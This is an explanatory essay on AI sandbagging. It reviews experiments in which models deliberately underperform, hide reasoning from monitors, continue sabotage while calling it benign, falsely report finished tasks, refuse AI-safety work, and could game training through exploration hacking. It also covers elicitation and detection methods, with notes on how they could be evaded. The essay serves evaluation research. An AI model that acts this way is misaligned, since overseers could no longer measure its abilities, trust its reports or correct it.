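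In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that experiments in which researchers tell models how to behave reveal much. They compare research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts looked successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In the sandbagging experiment, researchers openly prompted the wrong answers by telling models to underperform, and compared the results with those of models told to answer correctly. This comparison cannot rule out that the models were simply following instructions.

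The criticism is sound if the question is what a model tends to do without being instructed. But van der Weij and colleagues were also concerned about developers, who may want a low score and can instruct the model to produce one. The model's obedience would then mislead an outside tester who sees only its answers.

### Giving a model a reason to do badly

Summerfield and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which the safety lab Apollo Research did not directly instruct a model to fail. Apollo gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, and told it that answering more than half of the questions correctly would prevent its deployment. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

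This is better evidence than a failure the model was told to produce, because the model had to connect the goal with the threat. Still, the prompt supplied the goal, the threat and the score that would avoid it. Some later tests give even more help. In the sandbagging test in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the prompt warns the model that it will be deleted if it shows advanced knowledge, suggests giving incorrect answers, and names one. The test checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the threat or the need to hide knowledge, and the heavy hint may do little harm for that purpose. But a wrong answer is no evidence of how the model would behave without the hint.

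In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) measured how persuasive a reason must be for models to score low deliberately. The models worked in a simulated file system, where one file contained the questions and another explained what the scores were for. In the control version, a low score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of abilities. The second version used a simple threat that a score above 50% would lead to unlearning. In the third, another AI model rewrote the threat for up to ten rounds, seeing after each round how far the score had fallen. The resulting threat used invented scientific evidence of irreversible damage and testimonials from supposed fellow models that had lost abilities and could barely form a sentence.

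The table gives the accuracy of each model on simple arithmetic.

| Model | Control | Simple threat | Optimised threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |

All the models read the explanatory file in every trial. The simple threat had little effect, but the optimised threat had a very large one. Guessing on the four-option arithmetic questions would score 25%, so GPT-4o-mini and Llama must have worked out most of the answers they avoided. Threats written for arithmetic also worked on school maths problems, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from about 95% to 17.5%, but its score on programming tasks barely changed.

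Chaudhary argues that the models were not merely following instructions, based on 2,419 cases in which a model had sandbagged. Chaudhary replaced the reasoning that the model had written under threat with its reasoning from the control version, which restored the correct answer in 99.3% of these cases. This shows that the written reasoning determined the answer, but not why the model reasoned that way. A model that treated the threatening file as an instruction to fail would also write reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the same swap would correct it. The rewriting model was trying to lower scores, so it may well have found text that works like an instruction.

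The paper's abstract also reports sandbagging with no trace of evaluation awareness in the reasoning, but the paper's own figures show only about three such cases among the 2,419. Far more often, the reasoning showed an intention to underperform but the answer was still correct. On MMLU's science questions, this happened in 78% of the cases that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in the control version. In one example, the model wrote that it would choose option B to preserve itself, then submitted A, the correct answer.

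In *Propensities Please*, Kimi K2.6's sandbagging rose from 43% to 96% after training on synthetic documents, but its system prompt instructed it to score low enough on dangerous-capability tests to seem safe, without revealing that it was doing so. The prompt also gave Kimi a single goal, to help as many users as possible, and warned that a high score on such a test would lead to further training that ended this work. Without the note that presented the questions as such a test, Kimi never sandbagged, before or after the training.

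The training made Kimi more likely to accept the note as true, but hardly changed how often it followed the instruction once it had accepted the note. The training documents described the fictional test as if it existed. Before the training, Kimi expressed doubt about the note in half of the cases, and in nearly all of those it answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it sandbagged about 95% of the time. After the training, it accepted the note in almost every case and sandbagged in 99% of them. When the researchers altered details of the scenario or the note, the rise was smaller, from 47% to 86%.

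A model may recognize that a tester's story about the purpose of a test is false. A low rate of sandbagging may then be due to the model's doubts, and the rate could be much higher if the model believed the story.

### The role-play objection

Summerfield and colleagues also object to tests that induce bad behaviour without ordering it. A language model can take on many characters. Researchers often write a scene in which an AI system is under threat, and the model may simply continue it the way such stories usually go. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt people or behaving like a gangster after the show.

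One remedy they suggest is to keep the structure of an experiment and change its story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between the two. This seems harmless, but a model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may be doing the same thing. A sandbagging test could similarly use a trivial penalty, such as ending a quiz early if the score passes 50%. If this lowered scores as much as a threat of deletion does, there would be no reason to attribute the effect of the threat to self-preservation.

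The objection does not apply to all of the evidence. Anthropic's drawing prompt contained no scene, no threat and no instruction to deny anything. *Propensities Please* also tested a model organism whose bad tendency came from its training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B to seek reward. *Propensities Please* cast this model as a sales assistant that earned a reward for each sale. The prompt said that a classifier checked the model's honesty, but did not tell it to pursue a hidden goal.

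With the classifier on, the model misled customers by leaving out important terms less than 1% of the time. The rate was 9% when a notice stated that the classifier was off, and rose to 33% after training on documents that supported the notice. The original GPT OSS 120B stayed well below 1% after the same kind of training, so the scenario alone did not produce the behaviour. But the model was concealing information from customers, not underperforming on a test, and researchers had introduced the tendency.

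The objection that models are role-playing also matters less to someone who relies on the score. If a model plays a threatened machine whenever a test looks dangerous, its score will be too low whatever the reason. The objection matters more for predicting how often this will happen, because ordinary tests don't give the model a script to follow. In Chaudhary's experiment, plainly stating the stakes did not change the scores much, at least for those three older models.

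### Looking for unprompted sandbagging

Before building its model organisms, *Propensities Please* looked for a model that would hide its tendencies without being told to. It tested 13 open-weight models in situations where the model faced a threat, such as decommissioning, and could escape it by misbehaving. No model showed signs of behaving well only because someone might be watching, which would involve the same kind of calculation about the tester that sandbagging depends on. Most either declined to misbehave on grounds of honesty or misbehaved even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the test.

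This search depended on reading the models' reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model can underperform on evaluations undetected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do so but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol overall.

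Still, the findings make it harder to trust a search that turns up nothing. The AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical report on the model, as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra already sandbags on safety-related tasks that it doesn't like. Williams is well placed to notice sandbagging, but his worry doesn't establish that it is happening.

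According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognised it was in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. A model can sandbag selectively on tests only if it can tell them from ordinary use. But recognising a test doesn't show that a model failed it on purpose, and the 13 open-weight models also recognised when they were being tested.

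## Do AI systems try less hard at protective work?

Among protective tasks, researchers have looked hardest for poor effort in AI safety research, the work of making AI systems easier to monitor and correct. Developers now give part of this work to the models themselves. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes eight ways a model with bad goals could contribute to a catastrophe. In the first, diffuse sandbagging, a model repeatedly does safety research slightly badly because good results might lead to its own disempowerment. It writes slow or buggy code, follows unpromising ideas and misdiagnoses faults. Every researcher does these things sometimes, so no single lapse would stand out, but the model would do them more often than its general ability predicts.

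### A simulated laboratory

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute looked for such behaviour in four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview") and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. A second AI model played the human researchers and made up the results of the assistant's commands. The institute copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the simulation realistic.

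In every scenario the assistant had to monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, and it had chances to do the job badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the target model was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone. Some purposes concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to report users to the authorities without good cause or to preserve itself. Others were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing its tool-use errors.

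The researchers did not confirm any cases of sabotage by the four models. An AI grader flagged a few transcripts, but people reviewed some of these and judged them all to be false alarms. In most of those, the model had given reasonable grounds for a suboptimal choice.

Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, however, frequently refused the safety tasks and refused the ordinary ones much less often. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less overall. In some refusals, the model objected to the task's aim, arguing for example that self-preservation can be valid or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. In others, it said that it should not take part in its own training, or that the change was too far-reaching to make without staff approval.

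None of these replies is a claim of incapability. The models declined openly, and the reasons they gave were moral or procedural. Self-protection does not explain the refusals well either, because they were about as common overall when the scenario concerned some other model. (That comparison is imperfect, since the assistant might have taken the other model for its replacement.)

The refusals were often not final. When working alone, the two models frequently signalled that they had finished a task they had not attempted. They then received automatic messages telling them to continue, and after two or three rounds they sometimes did the work. Sonnet 4.5 also refused some of the institute's real work, including a request to format descriptions of these scenarios. In another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help after a researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered, but Opus 4.5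 Preview still refused.

This study comes close to comparing protective work with profitable work, because it changes the purpose and keeps the method the same. But its refusal rates do not apply to safety research in general, because the researchers chose safety purposes that they expected to provoke unusual behaviour, based on earlier sessions with two of the models. The ordinary tasks also did not always stay ordinary. The AI playing the user had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a mathematics project into one on solving pupils' homework for them, which the models sometimes refused.

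### Fewer refusals, unfinished work

In April 2026, the institute published a larger test, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in which Kirk, Souly and colleagues evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to the institute's summary, the test had 297 scenarios, and the models worked through each task without human help. Again, no model began sabotage unprompted. Refusals fell almost to zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview.

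The true sabotage rate could still be about 1% despite 297 clean results, or somewhat higher because the scenarios share many components. At a 1% rate, a company that ran 100,000 such sessions would have 1,000 cases of sabotage.

The reason for the drop in refusals is not public. Anthropic had reported a similar improvement in Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) at first asked for an analysis of its cause. METR withdrew the criticism after Anthropic explained it privately. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models had become more willing to help with safety work in general or whether Anthropic had trained away this one behaviour.

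In a second test, each model took over a task in which earlier steps had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented the work as benign although its reasoning showed otherwise, and the institute does not know why. These rates are weaker evidence about effort than the first test's results, because continuing someone else's sabotage differs from starting it. They matter most when one model takes over another's work on a shared project. The zero for Opus 4.7 Preview should also be read with caution, because that model raised the possibility of a test unusually often.

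The finding most relevant to effort is that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. This could be diffuse sandbagging, but the models may also leave long tasks of any kind unfinished. METR observed that Opus 4.6 often rationalises an incomplete solution, for instance by calling it "directionally correct", and did not describe this as specific to safety work. If a model leaves commercial projects unfinished just as often, its incomplete safety work doesn't show that it tries less hard at safety.

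*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other tests in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents, deliberately sabotaged code and mislabelled material. These case studies show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sandbag often on safety research, mainly because its tests had found no goals that would lead the model to do so. It also estimated that selective sandbagging would probably no more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all critical work. A delay of that size would matter if a safeguard had to be ready before the next model.

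Anthropic rewards its models for success on many coding and machine-learning tasks, which discourages deliberate failure on those tasks and probably on similar safety work. But at the time of the report, it did not optimise directly for performance on safety-specific tasks. A model could therefore be worse at safety research because it has had less practice, without failing deliberately. That shortfall would come from the operator's choice of what to train.

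According to Anthropic, scores on safety-relevant and capability-focused tests improved similarly from one model to the next. This is reassuring about the trend but does not rule out a constant gap. If every model scored ten points lower on safety work than it could, both sets of scores would still rise together. Anthropic was not confident that comparing results across research areas would reveal sandbagging, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

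METR mostly agreed that this risk was low for Opus 4.6, but found the argument weak because it relied on tests that the model might have recognised as artificial. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, not evidence of poor research.

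### Does it matter who benefits?

A model can sandbag for its own ends only if its preferences affect its work. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for this link at the institute without telling the models to act on their preferences. They asked five unnamed models from two providers to choose between 72 entities that a user might donate to, two at a time. They repeated each of the 2,556 pairs five times and turned the choices into a ranking using Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

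Next, in separate sessions, the researchers gave each model work connected with the same entities.

| Work | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Favoured preferred entities in all five models (correlations of .94 to .98) |
| Refusals to give that advice | More common for less-preferred entities in all five (.57 to .83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for an entity | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, slightly lower in one, no clear relation in two |
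| Refusals to answer those questions | More common for less-preferred entities in one model, less common in one, no clear relation in one; two models never refused |
| Longer tasks with tools, done to benefit an entity | No significant effect in any model |

The reasons the models gave for refusing to advise also varied with their preferences. In three models, 51–61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 96–99% of those involving the most-preferred quarter. Appeals to neutrality fell from 27–30% to 1–2%. A fourth model cited neutrality throughout. As in Anthropic's "Won't vs. Can't", the stated reason is a poor guide to the cause, because the request had not changed in any way that would make neutrality matter more.

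The reading test, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Only the beneficiary changed. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

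The longer tasks could not have revealed an effect that small. They came from GAIA (problems for AI assistants) and Cybench (hacking challenges), and used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. On Cybench this gave 400 runs per group. If a model solved about 80% of them and the runs were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points between the groups.

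Slama and colleagues also kept the models' written reasoning to a minimum. They were measuring automatic tendencies, which they think probably come from associations in the training data, so the study does not address whether a model would underperform as part of a plan.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work on tasks such as persuasive essays, grant abstracts and translations. No model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred, although telling the models to make the greatest possible effort did improve their writing. Models wrote worse when the outcome was plainly harmful, such as funding for bioweapons, even when they did not refuse.

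This last result may matter for protective work, which often has to mention the harm it is meant to prevent. A request to test a model for deception can look like a request for help with deception. When Sonnet 4.5 refused to format the institute's scenarios, one reason it gave was that they involved deception. A model trained to avoid harmful work could therefore do worse at some safety research even if it has no preference against safety.

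### Less secure code under political triggers

A larger difference in quality appeared in code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, changed only the description of whom the code was for, with 121 wordings, and sent each prompt five times. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt named no customer or place, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

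Each wording produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also rests on 250, the gap in that single comparison is a little over two standard errors. Among 121 wordings, a few would probably show a gap that large by luck. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several triggers, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), but does not state whether it corrected for the number of wordings. An AI judge scored the code. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

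In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site but did not include a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were far less severe. The two requests differed in more than the name of the group, so they are not a matched pair.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but it replied only that it "can't assist with that request". The plans are good evidence that the model could have attempted the task. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

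CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the Chinese government's political line may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that the association spread to unrelated work. If so, the people who most need secure software could get worse code without anyone intending it.

### Which tasks models choose

Protective tasks also involve different kinds of work from profitable ones, and models do not treat all kinds alike. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. When one option was twice as long as the other, models were more likely to pick the shorter one for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of work required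 the same length of output. This difference was larger in more capable models.

The models also avoided questions when the asker would not welcome an honest answer. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven. Much protective work is both tedious and unwelcome. For example, someone has to review thousands of flagged betting accounts and then tell customers that they are losing more than they can afford.

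However, the preferences do not favour profit over protection. Work in real estate, retail and finance ranked low, and the models preferred questions written in a distressed tone. Wang and colleagues also measured the models' choices, not the quality of their work. They cut off answers to the professional tasks after 300 tokens (fragments of words), so those results cannot show whether a model does an unpopular job badly when it has no alternative, as is usual at work.

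### The missing comparison

Few studies pair a safety task with an equally hard commercial one and compare how well the same model does both. A study could ask a model to build two filters for a developer's training data, one to remove private information about people and one to remove advertising spam that makes the product worse. Both tasks would use the same documents, tools, computing budget and number of labelled examples, and researchers would score each filter by how many targets it finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. Skilled people would do both tasks first to check that they take about equally long.

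The graders should not know which purpose the work served, which means removing the stated purpose from code comments and file names. They should also count refused, unfinished and poor work separately. If a model refuses the safety tasks it would have done worst, its average on the rest will be misleadingly high. People need to check the AI graders too, given the false alarms in the institute's first study.

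The models in that study mentioned the possibility of a test more often in safety scenarios than in ordinary ones, which could distort the comparison. A model that behaves better under observation might do its best work on the safety tasks, which would hide a shortfall. Researchers could draw both sets of tasks from real requests inside a company, or at least report how often the model mentions a possible test in each set.

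To tell whether a model is trying less hard or has had less practice, researchers would need to record how it works as well as what it produces. This includes how many approaches it tries, whether it tests its code, and how much of its budget is left when it stops. A model that regularly stops earlier on the safety version of a task is doing less work on it. If it works just as long but scores lower, lack of practice is the more likely explanation.

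The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap researchers want to detect. Suppose the model completes only one of the two versions in a quarter of pairs. Researchers would then need nearly 200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in completion rates at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for a five-point difference. If each of the institute's 297 scenarios had an equally hard commercial twin, the study would probably detect the ten-point difference but would more likely than not miss the five-point one.

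## How can a tester tell hidden ability from real inability?

Comparing paired tasks can show that a model does worse at protective work, but not whether it lacks the ability or has it and doesn't use it. To find out, a tester can try to raise the score, for example by improving the prompt or giving the model more time. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the ability. Each serious attempt that fails makes real inability more likely.

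Stronger methods require more access to the model. Anyone who can send it text can change the prompt, but fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of examples, requires the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a service that retrains it. Fine-tuning can teach the model a new ability, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the model had it before.

### Prompts, tools and computing time

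The easiest step is to improve the prompt, but the effect is hard to predict. Taylor and colleagues tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Many of these prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as the scores of models built to underperform, and different honest models responded to different prompts.

A tester can next give the model tools. A model that can run code, for example, can test its own work and fix mistakes. The operator decides which tools its product includes, so an outside tester may have to build missing tools or ask the operator for them.

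Tools help more if the model has enough computing time to use them. Testers measure this time in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes, and they can buy more without special access unless the operator sets a cap. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own set of hacking tasks, around 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

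The effect on time horizons was larger. AISI measured a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the most capable models on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. A company that gave profitable tasks the larger budget and protective tasks the smaller one could report a sevenfold gap in time horizon for a model equally good at both.

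A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly as the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, compared seven models on such attacks. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau.

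More computing time does not help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, giving them far more tokens than usual and letting them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gains in points. The last column compares a model's first submission with the best result it reached.

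| Benchmark | Usual budget and budget tested (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
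| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within a small budget. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps little when a model cannot check its own work. This is the case for much protective work, so an honest developer could use a lot of computing time and see no improvement. However, a model that was hiding its ability would probably gain little from extra time either.

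The gains from repeated submissions also need careful interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission is still a reasonable way to find out what a model can achieve.

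### Removing the refusals

If a model declines a task, the tester learns nothing about its ability. The developer may have a version without refusal training that it can share with the tester. Otherwise, a tester with fine-tuning access can train the model on helpful answers to requests it would normally refuse.

This anti-refusal training has also sometimes recovered hidden abilities. According to Taylor and colleagues, the studies where it worked often used training examples much closer to the test questions than their own examples were. When they trained models on answers to harmful requests in general, refusals dropped almost to zero, but test scores mostly fell too.

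Training that targets only open refusals could produce hidden underperformance, because the model may learn to give poor answers where it used to decline. After removing the refusals, a tester should therefore compare the model's new answers with its work on equally hard topics that it never refused.

### Abilities locked behind a password

When an elicitation method fails on an ordinary model, the method may be weak or the model may lack the ability. Password-locked models remove this doubt because researchers hide the ability themselves and can restore it at will. *Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study them: to see how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

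*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains how to build a password-locked model. For each problem, researchers collect one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. They train the locked model to give the strong answer when the password appears at both the start and end of the prompt, and the weak answer otherwise. The standard password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", to teach the model to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd sentence.

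Researchers can use the password to measure how much ability is hidden. Suppose the model scores L without the password, U with it, and E after researchers try to elicit the ability without it. The attempt has recovered (E − L)/(U − L) of the hidden ability. For example, if a model scores 30% without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises its score from 30% to 60% has recovered three quarters.

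Fine-tuning usually recovers nearly all of a model's hidden ability. Krasheninnikov (2024) reported in a talk that a few demonstrations of good answers were enough to unlock locked models on mathematics problems and the MMLU benchmark. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked the models in ways meant to prevent this.

Training a model on only a few examples helps a tester tell whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. A model can hardly learn organic chemistry from one worked answer, so if its chemistry score jumps after training on one, it probably knew the chemistry already. Simple tasks are an exception. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single successful game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them, including honest ones, then scored close to 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat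 the moves it had seen.

Real sandbagging may be harder to remove than a password lock, which is a trained habit with no purpose. A model that underperformed to serve some goal might do well throughout the training to avoid being changed, then underperform again on other tasks.

### Training without correct answers

Sometimes the tester has no good demonstrations. The best human experts may be worse at the task than the model could be, or the task may be too open-ended to have a reference answer. The tester then has to rely on weak supervision, which means training the model on signals that are often wrong or incomplete, such as a less capable model's answers or an unreliable grader's verdicts.

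Training a model on weak answers can teach it their mistakes. A strong model trained on a weak model's chemistry answers may answer like the weak model, and its low score would then reflect the tester's examples rather than its ability. On password-locked models, high-quality demonstrations restored almost all of the hidden performance, while lower-quality ones raised performance only moderately.

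Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, the tester grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This also unlocked password-locked models, except when the locked behaviour was extremely weak before training. Training can only strengthen successes that occur, and if the locked model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing a success. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model could deliberately fail so consistently that there is nothing to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.

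A tester who can neither demonstrate a task nor grade attempts at it can only train the model on other tasks, where answers are easy to check, and hope that the training carries over. If the score stays low after that, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

Testing the betting company's claim would present the same difficulty, even though its ranking system hides nothing. A regulator could ask an outside team to train a debt detector on imperfect signs of trouble, such as failed deposits and cancelled cards. If the detector found customers known to be in debt, the company's claim would be false. If it did not, the team still would not know whether better labels would have changed the result.

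### Adding noise to a model

A tester can look for hidden ability by adding random numbers to the model's weights, a method known as noise injection, which Taylor and colleagues call fuzzing. The noise should make the model worse. If its score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted a tendency to underperform while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. The tester repeats the test at several strengths of noise and divides the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. The method requires access to the weights but no correct examples to train on.

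Noise injection works well on models that have simply been told to do badly. Taylor and colleagues typically saw accuracy double in such models. In two models they had trained to underperform on some tasks, the ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it averaged only 1.09 on those tasks and 1.04 on the tasks where the models performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much for the ratio to identify sandbagging on a given task.

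Part of any rise comes from picking the best of several runs. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of being right, and the noise has no effect. The best of ten independent runs will average nearly 58 correct answers, which gives a ratio of about 1.15. A tester can avoid this by choosing the noise level on half the questions and measuring the rise on the rest. Even then, an honest model may show a rise because the tester has not prompted it well.

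### A test for feigned memory loss

Clinicians call the below-chance check for faked memory loss a symptom validity test. They show a patient a series of items, then later pair each one with a new item and ask which of the two the patient saw before.

On 50 two-choice questions, a person who is guessing gets 25 right on average and scores 15 or fewer about 3 times in 1,000. A score that low is strong evidence of deliberate failure, but a score at or above chance proves little, because even people who are faking rarely score below chance. Clinicians therefore combine several tests.

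*Below-Chance Blindness* tested the idea on three small language models in April 2026. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. When the prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

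Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely did not follow the instruction to do badly. In most subjects they kept their original answers to well over half of the questions. They could avoid correct answers, however. When the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, or about 4 right answers out of 167. Evidently, telling these models to do badly does not lead them to find the right answer and avoid it.

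The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to do badly. But in physics, its tendency to pick the middle options raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on the questions where the correct answer was option E.

To check whether the benchmark had attractive wrong answers in those positions, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* rotated the options of 2,000 questions so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

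A tester could look for this pattern by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers across the ten options. If pᵢ is the share of answers that go to option i, the evenness is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10, which equals 1 when the model uses all ten options equally often and 0 when it always uses the same one. Llama's evenness fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to underperform.

The signal has appeared clearly in only one model that was openly told to do badly. Nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts produce the same pattern in an honest model. The pattern held only for the answers as a whole, since Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on just 37% of the questions. A more capable model could avoid detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

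However, more capable models may be easier to catch with the original below-chance test, because Chaudhary's optimised threat pushed GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score far below chance.

### Formal and casual wording

If a model does badly only when it recognises a test, disguising the test should improve its performance. A tester can write each question twice, once as an exam question and once as an ordinary user might type it, with loose punctuation and spelling mistakes. A model that isn't hiding ability should do about equally well on both.

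An experimenter gave three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 200 biosecurity questions in formal and casual wording. The experimenter added a hidden instruction to answer wrongly if a question looked like a laboratory's test of the model's abilities, and correctly if it looked like a real user's question. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without the instruction, the wording made almost no difference, so the formal questions were not harder. The questions had to be open-ended, because in early trials the models treated even casually worded multiple-choice questions as tests.

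This result partly follows from the design, because the instruction told the models to react to the same feature that the experimenter was varying. If a model underperformed on a whole subject, whoever was asking, it would do badly on both versions and the comparison would show no difference.

A model may also recognize a disguised test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model recognizes the casual version as a test, equal scores on the two versions are not evidence of honesty. A tester could reduce this risk by using real user requests, with permission, and writing the formal versions from those.

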